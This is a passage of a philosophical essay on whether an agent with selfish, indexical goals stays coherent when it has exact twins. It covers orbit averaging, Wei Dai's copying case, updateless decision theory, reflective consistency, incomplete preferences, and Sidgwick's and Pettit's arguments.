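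Slightly different payoffs can make an agent with the group goal defect. If the payoffs are 5, 4, 3 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one cooperator and one defector still average 2.5, but two defectors get 3 each, so a causal reasoner with the group goal will defect if it expects its twin to defect, although both would get 4 by cooperating. An agent that treats the two decisions as linked compares 4 with 3 and cooperates. In general, the group goal makes cooperation strictly dominant only if the average payoff of a mismatched pair is higher than the payoff for mutual defection and lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

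Twins with the group goal play a *common-payoff game*, in which every player gets the same utility from each outcome. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves a theorem about such games. Suppose the players share a strategy, possibly a random one, and no small change that they all make together would raise the common payoff. Then no single player can raise it by deviating alone. This is because if one player could gain by switching to some action, all the players in that player's orbit could raise the common payoff by shifting a little probability towards that action.

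If the twins have found their best shared rule, the group goal gives neither of them a reason to abandon it, even if one stops believing that their decisions are linked. A selfish twin that stops believing in the link, however, will give up 3 coins for the chance of 5. The theorem guarantees only that a shared rule is stable. In the game with payoffs 5, 4, 3 and 0, mutual defection is also stable. If both twins cooperate with probability p, the average payoff is 3 − p + 2p², which falls at first as p increases from zero.

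### When only one twin chooses

Players in the prisoner's dilemma learn nothing before choosing. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that deciding in advance therefore makes no difference in the twin version of any such one-shot game. The selfish goal and the group goal can lead to different choices only if the example lets a twin find out which twin it is.

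Wei Dai gave an example in the comments on a 2011 post, *Where do selfish values come from?* In it, somebody is about to copy you, and one of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, you are equally likely to become either copy, so you expect 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser takes the single unit and 1/2 × 2 = 1 unit if it gives the two units away. You therefore hope the chooser will give. But if you turn out to be the chooser and are selfish, taking is worth 1 to you and giving is worth 0.

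| Goal and time | Take one unit | Give two units |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, before copying | 0.5 | 1 |
| Selfish, as the chooser | 1 | 0 |
| Group goal, before copying | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group goal, as the chooser | 0.5 | 1 |

The same thing happens in the two rooms if a machine picks an occupant at random to make the choice. A rule of taking makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally likely, and a rule of giving makes (0, 2) and (2, 0) equally likely. These probabilities are symmetric, so the goals agree. But once the machine has picked the occupant of B, taking leads to (1, 0) for certain and giving leads to (0, 2) for certain. The probabilities are no longer symmetric, so the proof doesn't apply.

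In this example, the two goals conflict only when the other twin would gain more than the chooser gives up. If giving had provided only half a unit, both goals would have favoured taking throughout.

Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". They use the same words but want different things. The group goal avoids this disagreement because it doesn't contain the word "my". Learning "I am the chooser" doesn't change what the goal refers to, so the last two rows of the table are identical.

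This stability requires the agent to translate its goal only once. The swap is no longer a symmetry of a model that includes the machine's choice, so an agent that translated its goal again could adopt "coins for the occupant whom the machine picked" as its goal. It would then take the single coin, even though it had earlier hoped the chooser would give.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A selfish agent that foresees the copying and can edit its own goal has a selfish reason to make both copies care equally about each other. If it stays selfish, whichever copy gets the choice will take one unit, so the agent can expect 0.5 units. With the edited goal, the chooser will give, and the agent can expect 1 unit.

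An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it would not choose to replace its own goal or decision procedure in this way. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Dai's post asks how one could build a selfish agent in the first place, and lists three designs:

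1. The utility function depends on the agent's perceptions, as in AIXI.
2. The utility function depends on the world and never changes. Its definition includes a description of the agent, detailed enough to identify it.
3. The utility function depends on the world but changes with experience. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

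According to Dai, only the unchanging utility function is reflectively consistent. The post tests this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for, say, £1, and on heads it pays the agent £10, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (10 − 1)/2 = £4.50. After seeing tails, an agent whose utility function depends on its perceptions, or one that has stopped caring about the heads world, counts only the loss of £1, so it refuses. One commenter checked this for a simplified AIXI that considers two environments, one for heads and one for tails. When it hears "tails", it assigns probability 1 to the tails environment, so not paying has the higher expected utility.

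Another commenter doubted that counterfactual mugging has a right answer and asked whether Dai had any other objection to a utility function based on perceptions. Dai replied with the copying case. That case is also the better test of selfishness, because an altruist who updates on evidence would refuse the mugger too. After tails, the altruist sees paying as a £1 loss to the world that benefits nobody. The group goal prevents the agent from reversing its decision when it learns who it is, but the agent must also choose its policy in advance to avoid reversing its decision when it learns how a coin landed.

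Dai points out that humans can't have the fixed design from birth, because their brains don't come with a detailed description of the person they belong to. Twins also pose a problem, because any structural description of one fits the other. Adding or averaging the selfish goal over everyone who fits the description gives the group goal.

Suppose an agent whose values change with experience has just learned that it is the chooser in the copying case. To become reflectively consistent, it could *freeze* its values and take the single unit, permanently caring only about the copy that got the choice. Or it could *rewind* its values to what they were before the observation and give two units to the other copy. Dai expects an AI that judges these options by its current values to freeze those values, since this serves them best. A human might instead regard the earlier change of values as a mistake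 and undo it. But somebody who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai also considers leaving the inconsistency alone, because people might value having a decision theory that isn't too alien. Dai doesn't choose between the options.

For twins, rewinding to before either has observed anything that distinguishes them gives the same ranking as orbit averaging. But the averaged goal covers only the agent's orbit, while Dai's agent would go back to caring about everyone.

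One commenter proposed treating selfishness as a value that the agent doesn't fully know yet. As the agent learns who it is, it learns what the value requires, so it doesn't want to lock in its current best guess. The analogy fails in the copying case because an agent learning an ordinary value expects all its copies to reach the same answer, but here the chooser and the other copy each learn to care about themselves. The agent still expects 0.5 if it lets them learn this and 1 if it prevents them.

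In September 2023, Dai listed seven open problems in decision theory, the first of which was that "indexical values are not reflectively consistent". Updateless decision theory avoids this problem only by defining utility over uncentred histories, which rules out indexical values. Humans do seem to have such values, and Dai saw no satisfactory account of what they should do about the inconsistency.

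Vanessa Kosoy replied that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and irrational not to. Kosoy compared people who don't to people who discount the future hyperbolically, whose present and later selves disagree about when to take a reward. A rational agent would settle such conflicts by negotiating with itself. The argument is convincing for an agent that hasn't yet been copied, since it can expect to gain half a unit from the commitment, but a selfish chooser who never made the commitment gains nothing by acting now as if they had.

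Another commenter suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should always serve the original. This goal is fixed, so it removes the inconsistency, and it is still selfish in a sense. It would work if the world contained a record of who came first, but neither of the agents in rooms B and C is the original.

A commenter in a 2026 discussion, *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, went further than Dai and wrote that every decision rule becomes "kind of incoherent" when combined with indexical selfishness. That seems too strong, because the selfish chooser has a clear preference and acts on it. The conflict is between this preference and the one the agent had before it was copied.

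### Binding commitments and unlinked twins

Commenters on William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* discussed what a selfish agent should do if it failed to commit itself in time. MacAskill criticises functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, with a case called Bomb, in which you must take one of two boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, which will kill you if you take that box. The right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there only if it expected you to take the right box, and it makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The theory recommends the left box, because people disposed to take it almost never find a bomb in it.

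Dai replied that one version of this objection works for humans. Suppose the predictor made its prediction by running a simulation of you, and the simulated person also saw a bomb. You don't know whether you are real or simulated. A selfish person could reason that the choice doesn't matter in the simulation, which ends as soon as they choose, while in reality taking the left box would kill them, so they should take the right box. Updateless decision theory can't produce this answer because its utility function doesn't specify which of the two is "me". Dai thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice but not for designing AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to give them selfish values.

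Another participant pointed out that even a selfish person would prefer, before opening their eyes, to make a binding commitment to take the left box. On this view, the intuition for the right box only reflects a failure to make a beneficial commitment. Dai accepted this but replied that the person could say, "no binding commitment was in fact made", and that the right box is rational given their values. Dai didn't know how to refute that without showing that selfish values are wrong, and the other participant agreed.

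MacAskill and Schwarz would both accept this kind of answer. MacAskill holds that defecting can be the right act even when it is best to be a cooperator, because which act is right and what sort of person to be are separate questions. Schwarz says that for someone already facing blackmail, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Reflective inconsistency thus gives an agent a reason to change its goal in advance, but it doesn't show that a selfish agent is mistaken to act on the goal it still has.

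The participant then suggested that the person could adopt updateless decision theory after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who failed to commit and saw a bomb. This function takes uncentred histories and recommends the right box. Dai saw nothing wrong with it, but said that such a person would no longer be indexically selfish, but selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. They might want to think for much longer before making the change, and without advanced self-modification technology, they probably couldn't make it binding.

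The participant's last proposal leads directly to the group goal. In many simple worlds, an agent with a utility function u over centred histories would want to commit to a function u′ over uncentred histories. To get u′, one writes down a version of u for each agent that "me" could refer to, and adds the versions together. For the two rooms, the versions are b and c, so u′ is b + c. This is the orbit sum, and it follows here from a selfish agent's own preferences, without the structure-only premise. (When the number of twins can vary, as in the coupon case, the choice between the sum and the average still depends on how the agent values worlds without it.)

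The participant added that messier worlds are more confusing. An agent may be unable to define a utility function over uncentred histories that distinguishes agent1 from agent2, even though the two are about to make different decisions. This can happen if the agent's world model leaves out a difference between the real occupants. For instance, the model might represent both as following the same procedure when a fault has altered the program in room C.

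Suppose that each occupant can either take one coin or give two to the other room. If both take, each gets one coin, and if both give, each gets two. If B gives and C takes, B gets nothing and C gets three. If their decisions are linked, a selfish agent would want to commit to giving, since it then gets two coins instead of one. Otherwise, committing costs it a coin whatever the other does, even if it doesn't know which room it is in. Uncertainty about which occupant it is therefore doesn't by itself justify the commitment. In Dai's copying case, the original could bind both copies at once, but an agent that discovers its twin by adopting a new world model has no shared original to do this.

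An agent that already has the group goal gives whatever the other agent does, because giving adds 1 to the average and taking adds only 0.5. If the occupant of B gives and the faulty occupant of C takes, B's occupant ends up with no coins and C's with three. The average is 1.5, which is better by the group goal than the average of 1 if both had taken. But by the standard of "coins in my tray", the occupant of B has nothing, and all the coins went to an agent that it modelled as identical to itself.

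## Ways to keep the goal selfish, and what each costs

Someone who dislikes that result can reject one of the premises that led to it. The obvious candidate is the premise that outcomes carry no mark for "me". Without it, the agent can keep a utility function on centred worlds, where the value of an outcome for agent i is the number of coins i has:

u((b, c), B) = b and u((b, c), C) = c

This function is equivariant, so the model's symmetry gives no reason to average it. The translation is also exact, because each centred state matches one state of the old model, the one with as many coins as the marked occupant has.

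The drawback is that the twins, like Armstrong's two nationalists, no longer want the same thing. Armstrong adds that the nationalists count as identical only while both say "my country right or wrong". If each replaces "my" with the name of a country, their beliefs differ. Likewise, the occupants of B and C run the same program, which contains the words "coins in my tray", but B's occupant prefers (3, 0) to (0, 3) and C's occupant has the opposite preference.

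This matters once they can tell which room they are in. Suppose they must agree on either (5, 1) or (2, 3), and both get nothing if they fail. Two agents with the group goal choose (5, 1) at once, because it has the higher average. Selfish twins have to negotiate, and Armstrong's anthropic decision theory has no method for dividing the gains. His principle that agents can commit themselves to future decisions doesn't help either, because he makes an exception for copies whose preferences differ.

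To plan with a centred goal, the agent also needs a probability for each position of the mark. If it gives each room one half, it expects (b + c)/2 coins from the outcome (b, c), the same value the group goal assigns. But agents with the two goals can behave differently when information is for sale. Suppose a machine gives one occupant four coins to drop into one of two chutes. One chute leads to its own tray and the other to its twin's, but the occupant doesn't know which. A selfish agent expects two coins from either chute, and four if it can first check where they lead, so it would pay up to two coins to check. An agent with the group goal would pay nothing, because the average is 2 whichever chute it uses.

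### Where the mark comes from

A mark for "me" can depend on where the program runs instead of describing the agent. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* compares it to a file offset, a number that gives a position in a file. The number refers to different data if somebody copies it to another computer, but to the same data if they move the whole computer. Similarly, "my tray" refers to the tray in room B because the program that contains those words runs in room B.

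This works only while the goal and the individual it concerns stay together. Another commenter asked about an agent that somebody carries in a backpack, or one that works over the internet. A similar difficulty arises if B's occupant writes a helper program and copies its own goal into it, because "my tray" then refers to the helper's tray, if it has one. Replacing the pronoun with a description of the room doesn't help, since every structural description of B's tray fits C's too. The occupant could write "the tray of whoever wrote this program", but then the model has to include the causal link between the writer and the program, because the reference depends on it.

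If an engineer can supply such a mark, the agent is coherent and selfish, and McFadzean's theorem doesn't apply to it, but it is still reflectively inconsistent.

### Describing "me" by a distinguishing feature

If the model has nowhere to put a mark, the egoist might use a description to pick out the entity it values. McFadzean finds that in all such attempts, the egoist names a feature, asserts that exactly one entity has it, values that entity alone, and treats cases where the feature isn't unique as negligible. He rejects the last step. He argues that a coherent agent can't ignore refinements of its model that it might come to accept, so a goal is unstable if a refinement could make its defining feature apply to two entities.

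That seems to prove too much. "The right end" refers to one cell of de Blanc's five-cell corridor, but a refined model might contain a fork and two right ends. The agent would then have to translate its goal again, but its present goal would still be coherent. McFadzean himself calls uniqueness "a structural property of the model", so the sensible test is whether a feature is unique in the agent's current model.

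He replies that causal continuity defines a class, not a unique member. If agent A divides into B and C, both continue A. This is correct for copying, but a class can have just one member. If A walks into room B while somebody assembles room C's occupant from a blueprint, only room B's occupant continues A. If both occupants have always lived in their rooms, their histories are separate and never branch. Then "whoever continues the person I was yesterday" only moves the problem back a day, because we would still need to specify which of yesterday's people was "me".

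McFadzean objects to favouring the original because two histories can give the same predictions but differ on which agent came first. This objection works if no trace of the order survives. But if the new model includes a builder's date over each door, being the older room is a structural feature like any other. He also objects to using location, because coordinates belong to a description and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. This rules out "the room at position 0" but not "the room next to the boiler", since choosing a new origin doesn't move the boiler.

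McFadzean argues that tying the goal to a kind of hardware restores the symmetry if both agents run on that kind. If only one does, he considers the goal brittle, because a better model might reveal other agents on the same hardware. Brittleness is a real drawback, but it doesn't make the goal incoherent. He is more convincing about agents that give more weight to instances with more computing power, which he says replaces "me" with an aggregation rule. For example, if B's occupant runs on twice as much hardware as C's, the goal might become (2b + c)/3. With equal hardware, it is the group goal.

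An agent might also dismiss twins as too unlikely to matter. McFadzean answers that the agent's values must be robust to any symmetry with a nonzero probability. But de Blanc expected an agent to spread its probability over many models and translate its goal into each. It could give 1% to a model with an exact twin, use (b + c)/2 there, and use b in models that single out its own tray. Its choices would then be mostly selfish even though it had taken the twin into account.

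A harder problem is that all these features can single out one occupant without making the goal selfish, because a selfish agent has to know whether the description fits it. Suppose the boiler is next to room B and neither occupant can detect it. If both adopt the goal "coins in the room next to the boiler", C's occupant works to get coins into room B.

### A scratch on the wall

A scratch on B's wall can change the goal as abruptly as a slightly faster coin dispenser can. If B's occupant can see the scratch, its goal is b, and the outcome (0, 10) is worth 0. If the rooms match exactly, its goal is (b + c)/2, and the same outcome is worth 5.

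Suppose an agent adopts the model with matching rooms and later discovers the scratch. Its old and new models are almost the same, so by de Blanc's standard for nearly isomorphic models its goal should carry over almost unchanged, and (0, 10) should still be worth about 5. But an agent that learns about the second room and the scratch at the same time goes straight from "coins in my tray" to b, so it values (0, 10) at 0. The two agents started with the same goal and ended with the same model, but they want different things because only the first learned about the second room before the scratch.

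Similar jumps occur in equivariant networks. In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) study substitutes that need less computation than averaging over a whole group of symmetries. One substitute converts each input to a standard form, for example by rotating a set of points until the first lies on a fixed axis. The rotation is undefined when the first point is at the centre, and when that point is near the centre, moving it slightly can turn the whole figure around. Another substitute averages over a smaller set of symmetries that depends on the input. Dym and colleagues prove that for some common groups, including the rotations of a plane, no average over a finite set of this kind keeps every continuous function continuous. Averaging over the whole group does, as do suitable weighted averages whose weights change gradually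 with the input.

Orbit averaging can still jump, even though it uses a whole group, because that group contains only the model's own symmetries and the scratch removes the swap from it. If the model counts as the input, the set of symmetries depends on the input, as in the discontinuous cases. An agent could avoid the jump by averaging over B and C whether or not they match, but if it did this for every pair of agents, it would be averaging its goal with those of unrelated agents.

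### Weighting the twin by similarity

Weights offer a way out here too. When Armstrong discussed Jack and Roger, he mentioned selfish goals that give near-copies partial credit for their similarity. Let s be the similarity of the two occupants and their rooms, from 0 for strangers to 1 for exact twins. The goal of B's occupant could then be

(b + s · c) / (1 + s)

| Similarity s | Goal of B's occupant | Value of (0, 10) |
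|---|---|---|
| 1 | (b + c)/2 | 5 |
| 0.99 | (b + 0.99c)/1.99 | 4.97 |
| 0.5 | (b + 0.5c)/1.5 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | (b + 0.1c)/1.1 | 0.91 |
| 0 | b | 0 |

A scratch that reduces s from 1 to 0.99 costs 0.03 coins instead of 5. The formula removes the jump but doesn't specify how to measure similarity. One natural option is to compute de Blanc's mismatch score D between the model and its swapped version, and set s = e^(−λD) for some positive λ. For a difference of degree, such as a slightly faster coin dispenser, D is small and s is close to 1. But if B's camera always shows a scratch and C's never does, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite and s falls to 0, so a plainly visible scratch doesn't count as a small difference. The structure doesn't determine λ either. With D = 0.1, s is about 0.9 for λ = 1 and about 0.00005 for λ = 100.

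De Blanc's method can supply weights without a λ. In the small model where a machine randomly refills the trays, suppose the agent's camera shows room B with probability q and room C otherwise. The map φ then sends (1, 0) to "coin" with probability q, and the translated goal is qb + (1 − q)c. As q rises from 1/2 to 1, this goal changes gradually from the mean of b and c to b alone. However, q measures how well the agent can locate its camera, not how much the occupants resemble each other, so a visible scratch would raise q to 1 immediately.

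If the similarity weight s can change with the outcome, B's occupant can raise the value of (0, 10) by polishing out the scratch, and the value of (10, 0) by making a deeper one, although no coins move. To prevent this, the agent would have to fix s in advance. Near-twins also still disagree slightly. With s = 0.99, each occupant would give up a coin only if the other gained more than 1.01. The agent's own tray can also get little of the total weight, even when there are many slight differences between rooms. In a very long row of rooms where similarity falls by 1% with each step, the weights on each side of the agent sum to 99, so its own tray gets only 1/199 of the total.

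### Choosing a twin by lot

A translation rule could instead toss a fair coin and return b on heads and c on tails. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) describes models in which the probability distribution of the output is symmetric, though each single output need not be. The coin toss is symmetric in this sense because exchanging the rooms swaps b and c, and each still has probability one half.

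Iron behaves similarly when it cools. Without an external magnetic field, the atoms in each small region align in one direction, though the laws of physics make every direction equally likely. Xie and Smidt use this idea to let an equivariant network produce a less symmetric output. They keep the network unchanged and give it an extra input, drawn at random from a set that the symmetries map onto itself. For the two rooms, the extra input could be a token that points to one of them.

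Drawing lots gives the agent a goal that favours one tray, but it may be the wrong tray. If the occupants draw separately, there is a one in four chance that each serves its own tray, a one in four chance that each serves the other's, and a one in two chance that both serve the same tray. If the programmer draws once and installs the result in both rooms, both occupants always serve the same tray, so one of them always works for the other.

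A selfish agent has a more practical objection to the lot than McFadzean's complaint about coherence, which is that the lot can leave each occupant with fewer expected coins than the group goal would. Suppose a machine lets one occupant choose between (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), where each pair lists the coins for b and c. An agent that has drawn b chooses (3, 0), and one that has drawn c chooses (0, 3), so each occupant expects 1.5 coins before the draw. With the group goal, the chooser picks (2, 2) and each occupant gets 2.

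If the menu is symmetric, the lot cannot do better than this in expectation. Let x be the outcome that an agent with goal b would choose. With goal c, it would choose the mirror image of x, provided it breaks ties in the same way. B's occupant therefore expects half the coins that x puts in B plus half the coins that x puts in C, which is the group goal's value for x. An agent with the group goal maximises this value.

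The lot has the advantage of leaving the agent something to pursue when the goal is competitive. Averaging reduces b − c to zero, while the lot selects either b − c or c − b without scaling it down.

### Acting only where the translations agree

Finally, the agent could keep both b and c and prefer outcome x to outcome y only when at least one translation ranks x higher and neither ranks it lower. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study rankings of this kind, in which x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in a set gives x at least as high a value as y. The swap exchanges b and c, so it leaves the set {b, c} unchanged.

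| Comparison | According to b | According to c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (1, 1) | (2, 2) is better | (2, 2) is better | (2, 2) is better |
| (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (3, 0) is better | (0, 3) is better | No ranking |
| (4, 0) and (0, 3) | (4, 0) is better | (0, 3) is better | No ranking |
| (3, 0) and (1, 1) | (3, 0) is better | (1, 1) is better | No ranking |

Lacking a ranking is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between (3, 0) and (0, 3), an extra coin would make (4, 0) better than (0, 3), as it does under the group goal. Here, (4, 0) and (0, 3) remain unranked even with the extra coin.

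An agent of this kind violates completeness, the axiom that any two options are comparable. Robert Aumann, who in 1962 gave the first systematic theory of expected utility without the axiom, found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". McCarthy and colleagues prove that, for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, any ranking that satisfies independence and a continuity condition comes from some set of utility functions, each of which values a lottery at its expected value. An agent can therefore give up completeness and keep the rest of expected utility theory.

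Keeping independence can require an agent to prefer a lottery to what she has, even though she prefers none of its possible results. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks but can't always compare them. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. A fair coin will decide which of the two trades she gets. On average she gains one marble and one matchstick, which she would like. Lederman first finds it bizarre that she should prefer the coin flip to what she owns, since she prefers neither trade and doesn't care about coin flips as such. He then derives that preference from independence and the assumption that she values gambles in marbles alone, or in matchsticks alone, at their average.

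Moving from (1, 1) to (3, 0) or (0, 3) is equivalent to making one of Mira's two trades at half the stakes. A fair coin flip between (3, 0) and (0, 3) is worth 1.5 according to both b and c, so the agent prefers the flip to a guaranteed (1, 1), although it prefers neither outcome to (1, 1). This seems less bizarre than in Mira's case because Mira wants both marbles and matchsticks, whereas the agent wants coins in one tray, and the flip puts more coins in that tray on average, whichever tray it is.

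Sequences of choices are riskier. An agent with (4, 0) has no preference against trading it for (0, 3), or against then trading (0, 3) for (3, 0). After both trades, it has something it considers worse than what it started with. *why not subagents* discusses a decision rule that avoids such losses without making preferences complete, but the agent has to look ahead instead of judging each trade alone. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also argues that incomplete preferences are compatible with rational choice over time, using a puzzle about a diving holiday and a safari.

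The larger drawback is that the set often fails to rank the agent's options. If a machine lets B's occupant choose between taking one coin and giving two, the outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the translations b and c disagree. With a million twins, a single loser prevents a ranking, even if everyone else gains. The group goal agrees with the set wherever the set gives a ranking, because an outcome that b and c both rank higher also has the higher mean, and it ranks the remaining pairs too. Any weighted mean of b and c with positive weights would do this, but only equal weights are invariant under the swap. An agent that starts with the set and has to act on every choice therefore has a reason to return to the average.

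| Option | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Centred goal | The original selfish goal, exactly | A goal that the twins share, and a model without a mark for "me" |
| Distinguishing feature | A single function of (b, c) that favours one tray | Any answer for exact twins, stability under small differences, and certainty that the tray is the agent's own |
| Similarity weights | A gradual change from b to (b + c)/2 | Full selfishness towards near-twins, and a non-arbitrary measure of similarity |
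| Choice by lot | A goal that favours one tray, even if the old goal was competitive | Invariance of the goal drawn, and any assurance that the agent serves itself |
| Set of translations | Equal treatment of b and c without merging them | A ranking of many outcomes, and safety in trades for an agent that doesn't look ahead |
| Orbit averaging | One invariant goal that ranks every outcome and that the twins share | Any preference for the agent's own tray over its twin's |

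## Judging the result: acceptable consequence or refutation of the requirement

Losing any preference for one's own tray over a twin's might be a discovery about selfish goals, or it might be the conclusion of a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a set of premises by deriving something unacceptable from them. A reductio succeeds only if the derivation is valid, the conclusion is unacceptable, and some premise is easier to give up than the conclusion is to accept.

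The derivation is valid, but it has two stages. The structure-only, uncentred and symmetry premises imply that U(b, c) = U(c, b), and further conditions, above all linearity, are needed to reach (b + c)/2. Someone who dislikes the group goal because it ignores how evenly the coins are divided can therefore give up linearity and use the minimum instead. If they object that it ignores *whose* coins they are, they have to reject one of the three premises, because together these imply that U(3, 0) = U(0, 3).

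### Meaning, rationality or design

Whether the conclusion is unacceptable depends on what one takes the argument to establish.

McFadzean treats the argument as one about what "me" can mean. He calls egoism a "semantic abstraction error" because the word could refer to either copy. But a word can refer to something definite each time it is used, even if its referent changes between uses. The day "today" refers to keeps changing, but a tenant who says on 1 March that the rent is due today means 1 March. "My tray" works the same way, so the argument fails as a claim about meaning.

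On another reading, the requirement is a demand of rationality, and an agent that knows it has an exact twin but still favours itself is making a mistake. A coherent, well-informed agent that favours itself without any identifiable error would refute this claim. Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether such an agent is possible.

Finally, the argument might guide whoever designs the agent. For AI alignment, *From Parfit to Invariance* argues that designers cannot base a system's good behaviour on its self-interest, because "itself" isn't a stable referent under reflection. They should instead anchor its values in something external, such as authority structures, operators or keys. This offers less protection than it seems to. If an operator gives orders in room B, the swap carries that operator to an identical one in room C, and "do what my operator wants" averages in the same way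 as "coins in my tray". An external anchor helps only if the model doesn't duplicate it along with the agent.

### Reasons to accept the group goal

Favouring one of two exact twins looks arbitrary. An engineer who had to write a single goal for both rooms, and wrote "coins in room B", could give no reason for choosing B. This is a good objection to a single goal, but a weaker one to two occupants who each look after themselves, because both follow the same rule and it treats them alike.

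The better reasons for adopting the group goal are practical. Unlike a selfish goal, it doesn't make preferences reverse in Wei Dai's copying case. Adopting it early also doesn't lower a selfish agent's expected utility, as long as each outcome is as likely as its mirror image.

Accepting the result doesn't commit anyone to general altruism. An agent with a slow coin dispenser gives no weight to rooms with fast ones. That makes the conclusion easier for an egoist to accept, but it also shows that the argument has little to do with an exact copy's welfare. If welfare were the reason for caring about an exact copy, a copy that differed only in having a slightly faster dispenser should count nearly as much.

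### Paying a coin to give a twin 1.01

Suppose that both occupants have adopted the group goal. A machine then tells the occupant of B which room it is in, and offers to take one coin from its tray and put 1.01 coins in its twin's. The average rises by 0.005, so the occupant has to accept. If the machine repeats the offer a hundred times, the occupant loses 100 coins and the twin gains 101. Nobody makes the twin a similar offer. (If the machine did, and both always accepted, each would gain 0.01 coins per round, and even selfish agents with linked decisions would agree.)

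This is the clearest candidate for an unacceptable conclusion. The best reply is that a selfish agent would have signed up for it in advance. Before the machine picked a room, each occupant had an even chance of losing 100 coins or gaining 101, for an expected gain of half a coin. But like Kosoy's argument for committing in advance, this reply gives no reason to an agent that has always lived in B, knows it, and never had the chance to sign up.

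The objection applies only to an agent that translates its goal before learning which room it is in. If the agent already knows its room, its translated goal is b, and it keeps its coin.

Not everyone finds the payment absurd. The classic argument for it comes from the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). He observes that we form the idea of a person's good on the whole by adding up the goods of different moments in one life, and the idea of universal good by adding up the goods of different individuals. He finds it self-evident that one individual's good has no more importance than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", and equally evident that a rational being must aim at good generally, not just at one part of it. He concludes that each of us should value another's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller or harder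 to secure. By this standard, the occupant of B should pay the coin even if the other room contains a stranger.

### The egoist's way out

Sidgwick himself explains how an egoist can escape. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it, Sidgwick can answer that an equal amount of happiness in somebody else is just as large a part of universal good. But an egoist who says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end *for him* has made no claim about the universe, and Sidgwick sees "no opening" for a proof against him. In the book's last chapter, he adds that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that he does not see how anyone could prove it irrelevant to what a person should ultimately aim at.

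Value from the point of view of the universe corresponds to a function of uncentred outcomes, whereas value for me corresponds to a function of centred ones. Sidgwick's argument therefore works only on an egoist who has already accepted the uncentred premise. The most serious objection to the translation argument is that it has the same limitation. A goal whose only input is (b, c) cannot specify which agent is "me", so it is unsurprising that the translation removes selfishness.

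A defender can answer that the uncentred format has practical advantages. Those are good reasons for a designer to use it, but they don't show that an agent makes an error by having a centred goal and acting on it. The argument therefore fails to establish a requirement of rationality unless someone supports the uncentred premise in another way.

Exact similarity doesn't supply that support. Shaver (2020), in *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage*, argues that Sidgwick's remark about individuals defends a presupposition of choosing egoism, that there are separate individuals, rather than arguing directly for egoism. Shaver suggests that Sidgwick had Schopenhauer in mind as someone who denied this presupposition. The occupants of B and C are separate individuals, however alike they are, because a coin can leave one tray and arrive in the other.

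If an egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for somebody else's, Sidgwick replies that one can just as well ask why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one later. That question is especially hard for anyone who agrees with Hume that the permanent "I" is a fiction and that a person is only a series of connected experiences. The goal "coins in my tray" already makes no distinction between now and later. An agent with the more self-centred goal "coins in my tray now" would lose its preference for the present if its model treated all moments alike and its goal could not refer to "now". An egoist who welcomes impartiality between moments but rejects it between twins needs to explain the difference. Sidgwick doesn't press the question about time because, on the common-sense view, people don't have to justify pursuing their own interest.

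### Reasons that everyone has in their own case

Centred goals might seem unfair in another way. Most moral philosophers accept *universalizability*, the requirement that if one agent ought to do something in certain circumstances, any agent in the same circumstances ought to do it too. People can often satisfy this trivially by describing their circumstances in so much detail that nobody else will ever be in them, but twins can't do this because every structural description of B's situation also fits C's.

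Pettit (2000), in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, examines what the requirement rules out. His subject is not egoism but theories that tell each agent to follow a pattern in their own life, such as non-violence, even when this makes the pattern rarer overall. He argues that universalizability puts such theories under pressure:

1. A pacifist judges that it is right for her to refrain from violence.
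2. By universalizability, it is right for anyone in her circumstances to refrain.
3. To judge an act right is to have a reason to prefer that it happens.
4. She therefore has the same kind of reason to prefer other people's non-violence as her own.
5. If a violent act of hers would prevent many by others, these reasons favour violence.

She began with a rule for her own conduct and now has a quantity to minimise, no matter who is responsible for it. An egoist who generalises "it is good that I get coins" to "it is good that anyone gets coins" likewise ends up with a total to maximise.

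Pettit's solution is to attach an index to "right", so that right-for-A and right-for-B are different properties. When A generalises, she should conclude that, for each person X, it is right-for-X that X refrains, not that it is right-for-A that everybody refrains. In the coin case, a fixed index makes B's occupant value both trays (invariance), while an index that shifts with the person makes B's occupant value b and C's occupant value c (equivariance). Both versions universalise, so universalizability alone doesn't require the group goal.

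Pettit thinks this escape has a substantial drawback, though not an "absolutely prohibitive" one. People who take it no longer appeal to any common value when they justify themselves to one another. Like egoists, or patriots from different countries, they understand each other because their concerns have the same form, not because they share them. He examines two other formulations, one by James Dreier and one by David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, and concludes that they only move the relativity elsewhere.

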